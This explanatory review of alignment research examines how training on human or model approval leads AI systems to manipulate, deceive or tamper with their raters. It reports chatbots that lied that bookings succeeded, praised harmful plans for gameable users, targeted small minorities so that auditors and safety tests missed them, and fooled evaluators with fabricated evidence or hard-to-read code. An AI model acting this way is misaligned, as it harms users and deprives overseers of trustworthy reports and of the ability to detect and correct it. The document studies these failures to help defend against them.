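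Initial reward can also push a person away from the preferences it is supposed to respect. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek dreams of being a poet but does nothing about it. An AI assistant that serves this initial ambition encourages him to write, but living as a poet changes his preferences, and he comes to score every further day at −10. The assistant would keep encouraging him because only the scores of his earlier, ambitious self count. Natural shifts reward would lead to the same result, because Derek would have stayed ambitious without the assistant and so the same scores would count.

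ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight. It considers only policies that are unambiguously desirable (UD), meaning that every version of the person gives the policy at least as high an expected total as inaction. From these, the system picks one that cannot be improved for one version without making it worse for another. For Bob, only inaction passes, because his original self rejects conspiracy content. Inaction is also the only choice for Diana, so ParetoUD protects Bob but never helps Diana.

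Unanimity does not always protect people either. In an example that Carroll and colleagues describe as rather implausible, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. An AI system can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three, and because he always drinks one unit less than he aims for, he reaches two. ParetoUD permits this because every version of him prefers the result to inaction, including the version who wanted two units and now gets them. Yet the anxious man scores his situation at −5, whereas he scored it at −1 before the intervention. Carroll and colleagues mark this outcome as hard to assess.

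### The clinical strategies beside the objectives

Several of the objectives resemble the five strategies that Meier and D'Sa describe for patients who give different answers with their stimulator on and off. Neither paper makes this comparison, and the match is only approximate:

| Clinical strategy | Closest objective | Where the match breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the answer at the usual setting | Privileged reward | Clinicians set the stimulator for other reasons, but an AI system can affect which state is usual |
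| Follow the latest decision | Final reward | A patient decides about a future operation, but final reward also rescores every earlier step |
| Follow the earliest decision | Initial reward | A patient's decision settles one operation, but initial reward governs every later step |
| Show the patient her own earlier reasons | None | The objectives combine scores and leave no room for one version of a person to persuade another |
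| Redesign the options until both answers agree | ParetoUD | Clinicians change the options, but ParetoUD takes them as given and compares them with inaction |

The case of Ruth, the fictional cancer patient whose choice of operation depends on her stimulator's setting, shows why the last match is weak. Suppose she would prefer either operation to none, whatever the setting. Exchanging one operation for the other would still make one version of Ruth worse off, so ParetoUD allows both and does not settle her case. Clinicians who redesigned the options would look for a third operation that she would choose under both settings.

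Understandably, no clinical strategy corresponds to real-time reward. A clinician who maximised mood at each moment would have kept stimulation at the raised level that left Coutinho and colleagues' patient laughing uncontrollably and unaware of how impulsive he had become.

The clinic and training differ most in who controls the person's state. The order of Ruth's consultations may decide which operation she has, but that order is largely accidental, and her surgeons gain nothing from one order over another. A system trained on the final verdict, however, can earn a higher score by bringing about the state in which the person gives a favorable verdict, so training can exploit a rule that is merely arbitrary in Ruth's case.

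### Cutting the path from the person to the score

Another approach tries to remove the system's reason to change the person, which avoids having to choose the right version of her. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, give the theory behind causal influence diagrams for tasks with one decision. The system has a control incentive over a variable X when, under every optimal policy, its expected score would change in some situation if X alone responded as though the system had made a different decision. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to a score.

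Their introductory example is a lecturer who wants students to do well in a test and must decide whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, which affects the test results, so the lecturer can have an incentive to control attendance. Illness also affects attendance, but the lecturer has no incentive to control it because the decision does not affect illness. This kind of analysis does not require knowing how a system works internally, but it does require a correct diagram. A designer who leaves out an arrow may miss an incentive.

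A social media feed scored on clicks can raise its score by selecting posts that change the user's opinions and, through them, what she clicks on. Carey and colleagues doubt that designers can do much about the effect of posts on opinions, so they propose scoring the system on the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. Changing her opinions would then no longer improve the system's score.

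The proposal works only if the prediction excludes the effect of changed opinions. A click predictor trained on ordinary browsing records may have learned that people click more after a week of alarming posts, and it would pass that pattern on to the system. Carey and colleagues suggest a predictor that treats posts as independent of each other, or one trained on people who each saw a single post. *Discovering Agents* (2022) uses the same example to describe the difficulty more precisely. When designers fit the user model to past clicks, as is common, a change in how people react to recommended content changes the model, which can change what the system learns to show. On that reading, the influenced opinion affects the system's policy again, even though the diagram of the redesigned score contains no such path.

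Even a perfect model of the original opinions would only implement initial reward, so the system could still lock in a user's old opinions or do to her what the assistant did to Derek. Carey and colleagues also warn that removing an incentive over one variable does little if another variable acts as a proxy for it. For instance, a feed with no incentive to change a user's opinions might still have an incentive to make her anxious, which could change her opinions.

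In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) extend the approach to many steps. They call a part of the world delicate if a good reward for it is hard to specify and deliberate action can easily harm it. A person's political beliefs are one example. To score an action, the designer calculates the total reward the system would get if the delicate part developed as it would have under a default action, while everything else responded to the action being scored. The system therefore gets no credit for rewards it could earn only by changing the delicate part.

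They illustrate this with an agent whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long route earns 1 point. A short route earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push him into the river. An ordinary agent pushes him and takes the short route. An agent with a path-specific objective treats his position as delicate, calculates its reward as if he were still standing there, and takes the long route. If he falls in by accident, it takes the short route. The method removes the incentive to push him without requiring the agent to prevent the fall or help him out of the river.

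Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method in a small simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. It reduced but did not eliminate the drift in users' preferences, without meaningful harm to accuracy. The simulated users came to like whatever they saw, so even a recommender that picked articles at random changed them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore say that the method makes a system safe only where the delicate part is stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. They consider stability hard to prove. A reviewer's attention is probably not stable in this sense, since she tires whether or not the assistant gains anything from it.

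### When there is no such thing as doing nothing

A path-specific objective requires a default action, and the definition of influence in DR-MDPs requires an inaction policy. Clinicians can switch off a brain stimulator, but many AI systems have no comparable setting. A feed has to show something, and an assistant that refuses to answer also affects the person who asked. If the assistant disappeared, the insurer's reviewer would need another source of reports, and reports by tired colleagues might change her standards too.

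In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction, because a recommender based on upvotes might show it by default, but they acknowledge that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. With that baseline, ParetoUD protects readers from clickbait. If clickbait were the default instead, a site that switched to ordinary news would count as influencing its readers. ParetoUD would forbid the switch and require the site to keep showing clickbait, because a reader who still trusts the site scores clickbait above news at every step and would rate any other policy as worse than the default.

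Natural shifts reward, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD all depend on the inaction policy. These include the two objectives that guard most strictly against influence, so the weakness affects the model where designers most need its help. The rest of the analysis still holds. Bob's scores conflict, and real-time reward favours turning him into a conspiracy theorist, whatever we call the alternative. Final, initial, myopic and privileged reward can be defined without a baseline, and their failures do not depend on one.

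Farquhar and colleagues suggest three partial substitutes: simulating what would happen under a trusted policy, assuming a rule for how the delicate state normally develops, or holding that state fixed at its present value. In their recommender with simulated users, all three reduced drift by similar amounts, with the trusted policy slightly ahead. This is encouraging, but they wrote the rules by which those users changed, and nobody has such rules for real people. Beyond a single step, experiments alone cannot identify the effects the method needs to estimate, so it relies on further assumptions.

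A developer could also compare two versions of a system instead of looking for a natural baseline. If users of one version end up with different standards from users of the other, at least one version has influenced its users. This comparison cannot show which group has the better standards, but it does not require imagining a person whom no system has influenced.

### Bias grows even when the rater stays the same

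All of these models concern people who change. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that approval can mislead a system even when people do not change. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user's beliefs even when they are false. In the paper's model, raters have a fixed bias and the answers do not affect them. Sycophancy in a language model is therefore not, by itself, evidence that training rewarded changing people's minds.

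The bias enters when the developer trains the reward model. On a prompt that contains a false belief, some answers agree and others correct it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the average lead of agreeing answers over correcting ones equals the average log-odds with which raters prefer them. Training then shifts the language model towards answers with high scores. In the ideal case, the new probability of an answer is

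π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y))

where π₀ is the original model, r is the learned reward and β measures how strongly training favours reward over staying close to the original.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that raters choose the agreeing answer in 55% of such comparisons. Its lead is then ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2 points. If the original model agrees with the false belief 30% of the time and β is 10, training multiplies the odds of agreement by about 7.4, and the new model agrees 76% of the time. Training has turned the raters' slight preference into a strong tendency to agree. A model that almost never agreed before training would change much less, because this kind of training only reweights answers that the model already gives.

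This effect may not occur even when most raters prefer agreeing answers. Suppose that agreeing answers win 55% of the time in nine comparisons out of ten, but in the tenth the correction is so good that 99% of raters choose it. The average log-odds of the agreeing answer winning are then negative, and weak optimisation makes the model less sycophantic. Strong optimisation can reverse this result because the exponential gives great weight to the highest scores, so a few very appealing agreeing answers may be enough to increase agreement overall.

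Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models on factual questions that included a user's mistaken view. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. When they sampled several answers from a language model and kept the highest-scoring one, sampling more answers made the model more sycophantic on these questions and less sycophantic on the others.

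The experiment supports the link from reward to behaviour better than the link from raters to reward, because it started with finished reward models and so does not show that biased raters caused the gap. The researchers also told the language model whether to agree or correct when they produced the 128 answers, and it might have answered differently without those instructions. The mathematics assumes unlimited rating data and perfect training, which are not available in practice.

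As a remedy, they propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of answers that agree with a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that keeps agreement at its original level. In the invented example, this penalty equals the 0.2-point lead. Developers would have to know during training which beliefs are false and reliably recognise when an answer agrees with one, even when the agreement is only implied. The researchers did not test whether this penalty preserves the other benefits of training.

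They also conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers, because that person may share the mistake. Nobody has yet tested this by comparing prompt writers' ratings with other people's. If it is true, a thumbs-up from a user is a worse guide than a rating from someone else, and developers could reduce the bias by having someone other than the prompt writer rate the answers, without first deciding which version of the user should count.

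## Simulations of systems trained on people they can change

The formal models show that an objective can reward a system for changing people. Researchers use simulations to test whether ordinary training would teach a system to do this. They write rules for how simulated people respond and change, train a system on those responses and examine what it learns. They can also look up a simulated person's preferences at any step, which they cannot do with a real user.

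### Recommenders that change their audience

A recommender judged on how well it predicts clicks can improve by making better predictions or by making its users more predictable. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) simulated a simple news site to find out when training leads a recommender to make its users more predictable. The site has ten types of user and ten types of article. Each time a user sees an article at the top of the page, her type's interest in such articles grows a little. Her type also becomes more or less likely to visit again, depending on how much the article interests her. The recommender can therefore change both users' interests and the mix of users who visit.

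The recommender was a small neural network that learned to predict the next click, with no reward for later ones. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, in which 20 recommenders learn side by side and, every ten steps, copies of the most accurate fifth replace the least accurate fifth. Accuracy rose faster with this selection, but users' interests drifted sooner and further, and the mix of visitors changed faster. The audience typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. The site's rules guarantee some drift under any recommender, so the finding is the extra drift that selection adds. When Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders of equal accuracy, selection produced more drift above 60% accuracy and less below. They plot the drift in units that mean little outside the toy site.

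In a simpler test that isolates the cause, an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting earns it half a point more now but loses it a full point at the next step. An agent that learns only from the current step's reward should always defect, and under ordinary training agents nearly always did. With population-based training and large populations, they often learned to cooperate, although the reward had stayed the same. Another algorithm, Q-learning, mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs without any selection between agents, though only from a particular starting point.

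This weakens the case for a short planning horizon as a safeguard. A company that trains each version of a product on immediate clicks, then keeps the version that did best over a month, adds a similar layer of selection by hand. Krueger and colleagues did not test that case, but they tested a remedy called context swapping. It moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner gets the benefit of any change it causes. Context swapping brought cooperation down to near its ordinary level in most versions of the simple test, but did not noticeably reduce drift on the news site. They think it works poorly there because the copies grow apart, so the best recommendations differ between copies.

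In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) trained a recommender to plan ahead for each user. It makes 30 recommendations, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a point per click. The five simulated users have different click rates. The "strong left" user, for example, clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Each right-wing article the system shows her multiplies her chance of clicking on left-wing articles by a random factor that averages more than one, up to a ceiling of 75%. Left-wing articles likewise raise right-wing users' chance of clicking on right-wing articles, while centrists' click rates do not change.

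The training method was a basic form of Q-learning that provably converges on the best policy. With a left-wing user, the system recommended centrist and left-wing articles for roughly the first quarter of its recommendations, which revealed her leaning. In the second quarter it showed her mostly right-wing articles, which she seldom clicked on. In the second half it showed her left-wing articles, which she now clicked on more often. It reversed the pattern for right-wing users and gave centrists what they already liked. It also used the strategy on kinds of users that were not included in its training.

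Showing the strong left user right-wing articles first increases total clicks because the effect lasts. Suppose that seven of these articles raise her click rate from 40% to the ceiling of 75%. Each gets 0.3 fewer expected clicks than a left-wing article would, a loss of about two clicks in total. The last 15 articles then get 0.35 more expected clicks each, a gain of about five in total. Because of the ceiling, her click rate can't rise by more than 35 percentage points.

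Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering. By their definition, a system exploits user tampering if its policy differs from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations did not affect preferences. They also tried a crude alternative that recommends at random for the first third of the session and then uses only the source with the highest click rate. It earned a similar reward, yet training produced tampering every time they repeated it. They consider this a reason for more concern, though it could also mean that a developer would lose little reward by avoiding tampering. However, the comparison is imperfect because about three of the ten random articles come from the opposing side and polarise the user by accident. Kasirzadeh and Evans did not test a penalty for tampering, so their study does not show how much reward would be lost by preventing it.

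### The price of a penalty

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) measures how recommenders change the preferences of simulated users. It represents a user's preferences as a direction on a circle. Each user moves towards preferences she expects the feed to satisfy while keeping some attachment to her current ones, following an economic theory of how people choose their preferences. Near certain points on the circle her choices become less random, so a recommender that moves her there can get more engagement. The researchers trained recommenders with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, either for the current step only or for the long run. Long-run training moved users away from their starting preferences and into one region of the circle. Training for the current step did the same to a lesser degree.

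Their penalty works by adding two terms to the score. One is the value that a user's initial preferences would give to the items she chose. The other is the value from the preferences she would have developed with a random feed, which stands in for having no recommender at all. The table shows the average totals when the researchers used the true rules of the simulation:

| Training | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by random-feed preferences | Sum |
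|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short horizon, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

With long-horizon training and no penalty, users were highly engaged with items that their original selves would have valued slightly below zero. The penalty raised that value to 6.21 and cut engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight, but a company that sells advertising might not consider it so. The sum is also weak evidence that users were better off, because the penalised systems were trained on the same three terms. The penalty increased engagement for the short-horizon recommender, but Carroll and colleagues call that system's behaviour somewhat arbitrary, so this is a poor basis for thinking that a penalty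 can avoid reducing engagement.

A developer would not know the true rules by which users change. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained a model of users on 7,500 records of simulated browsing, using only what users saw and chose, and then trained recommenders against it. The penalty still worked, since the sum under the true rules was 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it. However, the learned model estimated the sum for the unpenalised recommender at 7.17, more than twice the true value. It ranked the two systems correctly but understated the harm, and a developer working with real users would have only the estimate.

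The method also needs an assumption about how preferences lead to clicks. A developer with real browsing records could check the predicted clicks, but not the preferences behind them. Carroll and colleagues expect real users to change in more complex ways, for instance because their beliefs about the world change, and they expect the method to need much more data as a result.

All three teams wrote rules under which changing users increased the system's reward. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which the system would act on this incentive. Kasirzadeh and Evans based their rules on a heavily simplified version of research finding that political posts from the opposing side can polarise people. If those posts instead made readers more moderate, or drove them off the site, showing them would lose clicks and the same algorithm would stop doing it. The simulations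 show that a system given standard training can find a way to gain reward by changing users without anyone pointing it out, but evidence from real feeds is needed to establish that real people change as the rules assume.

### Chatbots and simulated approval

In more recent simulations, one language model plays the user while researchers train another. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) did this for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The chatbot being trained was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. A second model rated most of its replies from the user's point of view on a scale of 1 to 10. The researchers retrained the chatbot on the highest-scoring sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the lowest-scoring sixteenth as bad ones, then repeated the cycle.

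Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In conversations resembling therapy, the chatbot learned to give users the encouragement they wanted. One simulated user, a pharmacist with a gambling problem, was thinking of selling medicine from her pharmacy to pay for lottery tickets, and the chatbot called her plan clever. As a booking assistant whose booking tool always failed, it told users their bookings had succeeded. It also played down the dangers when users were unsure about trying something harmful, and agreed with extreme political views. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters developed similar behaviour. All of these models are small by 2026 standards, so the results are better evidence about this kind of training than about any current product.

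The chatbot did not need to plan far ahead, since the conversations lasted only one or two turns. When Williams and colleagues tried up to ten, training became unstable and produced no significant increase in harm. The chatbot also did not need to change anyone's values. Williams and colleagues call the behaviour "feedback gaming" rather than "tampering", which suggests a deeper and more lasting change in the user. In the insurance example, feedback gaming is closer to obtaining a false approval than to changing what the reviewer wants from a report.

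At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies, which is unrealistic for therapy. The researchers therefore split the users into a "gameable" group that would reward such replies and a group that would not. Background notes described the gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to give harmful replies to them and appropriate ones to almost everyone else. Treating the two groups differently earned more approval than treating everyone alike.

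The notes made the groups easy to distinguish, so Williams and colleagues also tried other cues, with the two groups equal in size. When the only difference was a favourite colour, red or blue, the chatbot learned to use that. When both groups opened with identical messages and no cue, it had to use the rest of the conversation to tell them apart, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others. These tests do not show that the chatbot could find a 2% minority without a clear cue, because acting on an uncertain guess brings less reward when gameable users are rare.

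This kind of targeting is hard for an auditor to detect. If 2% of users are gameable, an auditor who reads 50 random conversations has about a 36% chance of seeing none from a gameable user. The targeting also did not show up in published tests for sycophancy and toxicity, where the chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored the same as the original model.

Reading the system's written reasoning would not have helped a reviewer much either. Williams and colleagues asked a chatbot from the therapy setting, trained with users of whom 10% were gameable, to reason in a private scratchpad before replying. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user's well-being, sometimes misreading the user's situation to do so. A reviewer who judged the system by its stated motives could easily have approved it. The researchers caution that such text may not reflect how the model arrives at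 its replies.

### Safety training and filters

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix standard safety examples into every round of training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, the chatbot in the therapy setting remained harmful. But its scores on the public safety tests improved, so a developer who relied on those tests might have thought the problem was solved.

The second was to have another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. The researchers tried giving it a general instruction, a list of principles or a five-point harm scale. They also tried using rejected conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk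 users out of booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. That may be worse for oversight, since a traveller who is lied to about a booking eventually finds out that she has no ticket, but she may never question a suggestion to stay at home.

One problem was that the filter missed subtle steering. But even in the therapy and political settings, where it detected most of the harmful replies, the chatbot could learn harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained. A filter that judges conversations one at a time can pass many that are each nearly acceptable but together train the chatbot to behave harmfully.

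The simulated users are the weakest part of the study, because their ratings are a prompted language model's predictions of how such people would rate replies. In the simulation, the booking tool also failed every time, and users who took harmful advice had good experiences afterwards. Williams and colleagues respond that they wanted to show the behaviour can emerge, not how often it does, and that a small exploitable minority is enough. Some such users plausibly exist, but it is less certain that their ratings would be consistent enough to train on. A real company would also receive complaints and cancellations, which the simulation leaves out.

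### Approval without truth

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a shopping simulation to measure more clearly how training for satisfaction can affect honesty. In the simulation, an assistant helps customers find a product with a particular feature, such as 5G, but customers can see only the price. The researchers varied whether the assistant knew that the cheapest product had the feature, knew that it lacked it, or didn't know either way. They compared Llama models before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction.

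After RLHF, Llama-3-8b falsely claimed that the product had the feature in 67.9% of cases in which it knew the product did not, up from 11.8%. When the assistant had no information, it claimed the feature in 84.5% of cases, up from 20.9%. When the product did have the feature, it said so in 97.8% of cases, up from 87.5%. The three situations were equally common, so these rates imply that the assistant had information to support about 73% of its "yes" answers to customers before RLHF and about 39% afterwards.

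Liang and colleagues estimated what the model took to be true from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. They found that its claims to customers had become less connected to those estimates, so the model had not simply become confused about the facts. These probabilities measure belief only indirectly, but the rise in false claims does not depend on them. The experiment also does not require customers to change. They approve because they cannot see that the feature is missing.

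Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, remove people from the process. A language model solves a problem, and another model, or the same one, is asked "Is the answer correct?" The reward is the probability of a "yes". They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model, on school mathematics, where they could check its answers separately. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did when they trained it on the correct answers.

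When Rentschler and Roberts continued training, the reward kept rising but accuracy fell sharply, as the model learned to make its evaluator accept wrong solutions. The model's reasoning filled up with empty phrases that presented the answer as the only logical conclusion, or with many repetitions of the final answer. The researchers suggest that this exploited a tendency in the evaluator to answer yes.

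In this experiment the evaluator was the model itself, updated as it learned, so training may have changed the evaluator as well as the solutions. Accuracy also began to fall with two separate evaluators that stayed fixed, so changes in the evaluator cannot be the whole explanation. Averaging the verdicts of four models made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse. The generator found patterns that most of them accepted, so adding evaluators does not help much if they share a weakness.

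Showing the evaluator some correct answers worked better. Rentschler and Roberts did this for a small share of the problems and left the evaluator to judge the rest unaided. Accuracy stayed stable when it had answers for 10% of the problems and declined only slightly when it had 1%. The insurer could try something similar by including claims whose correct repair cost it already knows, though it can't work out how many it would need from a result in school mathematics. It also couldn't do this for qualities such as tact or fairness, which have no agreed answers.

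## Experiments in which people grade AI outputs

In most of the simulations, a language model supplied the approval. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) instead paid people to judge a model's answers from before and after RLHF, without telling them which version had written each answer. No evaluator judged the same question twice, so the experiment measures errors people made while judging, not lasting changes in their judgment.

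### Approval before and after training

One task was reading comprehension. The model received a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and wrote an argument for its choice. Groups of three to five people had established the correct answers with no time limit. The other task was programming, where a solution counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

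Wen and colleagues started from two small models, Llama-2-7B and Deepseek-Coder-7B. For the reading task, they tried one reward model trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such passages, and a more general one trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare replies from two chatbots. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model for the programming task. Evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers instead rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' verdicts, slightly below the 0.63 correlation between different evaluators' verdicts.

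Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, then judged the reading answers. They had the passage in front of them and three minutes per question. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Wen and colleagues had screened out careless applicants and paid more for correct verdicts. The table shows how the evaluators' verdicts changed with the model's training. False approvals are the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, counting only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

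| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' errors | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False approvals | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time. Error rates rose for at least 71% of evaluators in each condition, so a few gullible people do not explain the result. Evaluators used the full three minutes for both versions of the reading model and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540), so laziness does not explain it either.

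As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether their answers were correct. Accuracy then improved, and false approvals rose much less than with the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the imperfect rewards caused the problem, since the training method was the same.

### How wrong answers passed inspection

Even before RLHF, the reading model invented evidence, but evaluators often found it irrelevant or nonsensical. The model sometimes defended one answer at the start of an argument and the other at the end. After RLHF, it argued more consistently and its invented evidence was more plausible. On a question about funding for open-access journals, it supported the wrong answer with statistics that Wen and colleagues describe as fabricated, and the evaluator cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing. The model also picked out real fragments of the passage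 that seemed to support a wrong answer, which could mislead even an evaluator who checked the source. Other arguments contained causal errors too subtle for evaluators to notice in the time they had.

The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. Evaluators who could not follow the logic relied on tests instead, and the model's wrong programs tended to pass them. For one problem, its program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but it was clearly organised and its error was easy to find. The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that evaluators look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

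Wen and colleagues then tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. To build it, researchers record the activations when a model affirms that it is a helpful AI and when it denies this, and use the difference as a signal of bad behaviour. Other researchers had used this method on a "sleeper agent", a model they had deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared. Their probe scored 99.3%, on a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. The method did little better than guessing on the RLHF-trained model, even after Wen and colleagues replaced the probe with a small neural network and searched for the best settings.

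A sleeper agent is deliberately trained to have its flaws, so it may have a distinct internal state that the probe can detect. The RLHF-trained model may have had no such state, or the probe may have missed it. A model of this size may also have been unable to detect that its program was wrong. In any case, a developer who validated a detector only on deliberately sabotaged models would have had too much confidence in it.

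### Doubts about the reading experiment

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, attributes a significant portion of the original findings to major bugs in the code. In the reading task, the code cut most passages too short for the model to answer from them, so the model had little chance of learning to read better. The reward model was not given the passage at all, so it could not check an argument and could only reward how it sounded. Chandna and colleagues re-ran one setting with the problems corrected and did not reproduce the original result. They did not re-run the other settings. Wen has defended the original setup as realistic.

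The critics accept the general risk. Carroll also helped develop the formal models of changing preferences and several of the simulations. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people, and they say this has already happened in production systems.

Their critique weakens some of Wen and colleagues' conclusions more than others. The human evaluators had the passage in front of them, and they accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained. The experiment is therefore still evidence that a model can become more convincing to people when it trains against a judge that cannot check the facts. It is much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect when the model and the reward model both have access to the relevant text. The programming experiment has a different weakness. Its reward simulated a reviewer who writes two easy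 tests, but a developer who already had 34 tests per problem would presumably use them all.

The time limits forced evaluators to skim, since most people need more than ten minutes to read a passage of 5,000 tokens. Such limits are unrealistic for a careful audit, but perhaps not for routine rating, since Wen and colleagues point out that the anonymous users who supply much public feedback may spend about a minute on a verdict. They did not test how the result changes with more time, more skilled evaluators or more detailed feedback than a judgment of right or wrong.

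The models date from 2023, and newer evidence comes mainly from reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured five high-quality reward models, including the state of the art, and still found biases involving length, sycophancy and overconfidence. The scores also depended on the order of the answers and on the styles of particular language models. Their correction, which developers apply after training, reduced the simpler biases without making the rewards worse overall. More recent language models show a similar pattern to Wen and colleagues' models. Liang and colleagues report that RLHF increased the share of replies with a perfect rating by 48%, to more than 80%. In their shopping simulation, it also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements).

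### Defending a choice one did not make

Wen and colleagues' evaluators judged badly, but the researchers recorded the verdicts they gave. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether raters would notice if someone replaced their verdict with its opposite. Psychologists call the failure to notice such a swap "choice blindness". In the original experiments, people chose the more attractive of two faces. When researchers then presented the rejected face as their choice, people often explained why they had preferred it.

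Wu recruited 50 people online and had each compare 20 pairs of AI replies. After half of the choices, a page showed only the chosen reply and asked the rater to justify the choice. Four times per person, the page instead showed the rejected reply, under a heading that said the rater had selected it. Raters reported 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 people reported none.

One rater, for example, preferred a reply that explained why people call Lucifer the morning star, suggesting that people had first associated the planet Venus with the Devil. Wu then showed the rater the other reply, which called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the sun and moon. The rater praised this reply as specific and accurate and repeated its mistake as a reason for choosing it.

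The experimenter made the swaps, not an AI system, so the 91% figure is not an estimate of how often AI misleads raters or of how many labels in a real dataset are wrong. A rating platform normally records each choice as the rater makes it and does not ask for a justification afterwards, but errors in the record do occur. Wu cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used set of ratings. Correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples, and people found the bug only by manual inspection, months after the dataset's release.

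The raters' explanations also suggest that some noticed more than they reported. In 34.5% of the swaps, the justification fitted the reply the rater had originally chosen, not the one shown. Only 21% of justifications clearly drew on the swapped reply, and 35.5% were too vague to match to either. Language models did the initial sorting, so these shares are less certain than the count of reported swaps. Nine people who never objected during the task described the swapping in a questionnaire afterwards. They may have suspected a technical fault or not thought it worth mentioning. If a developer asked raters to confirm their choices, those who noticed a swap but kept quiet would give the same wrong confirmation as those who did not notice.

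Many of these choices were probably close. Wu's raters agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, and random choices would agree about half the time. When a person barely preferred one reply, a swap may be easy to miss and do little harm. Raters might be more likely to notice if their judgment of a dangerous medical answer were reversed, but the experiment did not test this.

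The study is also relevant to the clinical strategy of showing patients their own earlier reasons, though neither Wu nor Meier and D'Sa make this connection. People may accept and defend a false account of what they chose, so the strategy depends on an accurate record of their reasons.

### Wrong labels and the reward model

Wu also trained two small reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on 160,800 pairs of replies after randomly reversing between 0 and 50% of the labels. Wu measured signal strength by the average margin by which a model scored the preferred reply above the other. This margin halved when 16.3% of the labels were reversed for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one.

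Developers usually check a reward model by measuring how often it ranks a pair of outputs in the same order as people do. This measure barely showed the damage. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and reversing 30% lowered it by 4.5 points.

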